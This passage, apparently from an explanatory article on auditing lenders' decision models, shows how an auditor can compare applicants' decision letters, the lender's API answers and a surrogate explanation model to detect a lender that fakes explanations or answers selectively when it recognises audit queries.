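| Comparison | API returns the model's real decisions | API returns the surrogate's decisions |
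|---|---|---|
| API and letters | 0% | 12% |
| Surrogate and letters | 12% | 12% |
| Surrogate and API | 12% | 0% |

In the last column, the surrogate appears to explain the model perfectly until the auditor looks at the letters. In the middle column, the lender answered truthfully, and only the explanation is inaccurate.

The auditor should also check whether the surrogate's errors narrow the gap. With letters from 127 randomly chosen applicants, the auditor would find about 15 disagreements, and about 13 of them would narrow the gap by removing approvals from A or adding them to B. If an honest surrogate's errors were evenly spread, about 9 of the 15 would narrow the gap, and 13 or more would do so only about 3% of the time. Real errors are less evenly spread, so the auditor would also need to compare the result with results from honest surrogates.

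### A company that recognizes the auditor

The two-source test assumes that the company doesn't also give the auditor special treatment on its public website. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest that auditors change their internet addresses and imitate ordinary users' behaviour. Passing as an ordinary user is harder with a lender, because it checks applicants' identities and credit records, which the auditor can't easily invent.

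Letters from real applicants avoid this problem, but the lender also has a record of every decision. If the auditor queries the API about both past applicants and new people, the lender can answer truthfully about the past applicants, who might have letters, and lie about everyone else. The auditor would then find no mismatch between the letters and the API's answers.

The auditor can prevent this by sending only past applicants, chosen at random, without revealing whose letters it holds. Suppose it sends 1,000 and has letters from 127 of them, none of whom has complained openly. A lender that changed 80 answers would contradict about ten of those letters. The lender could be sure of avoiding contradictions only by answering truthfully about all 1,000, and the auditor would then measure the real gap.
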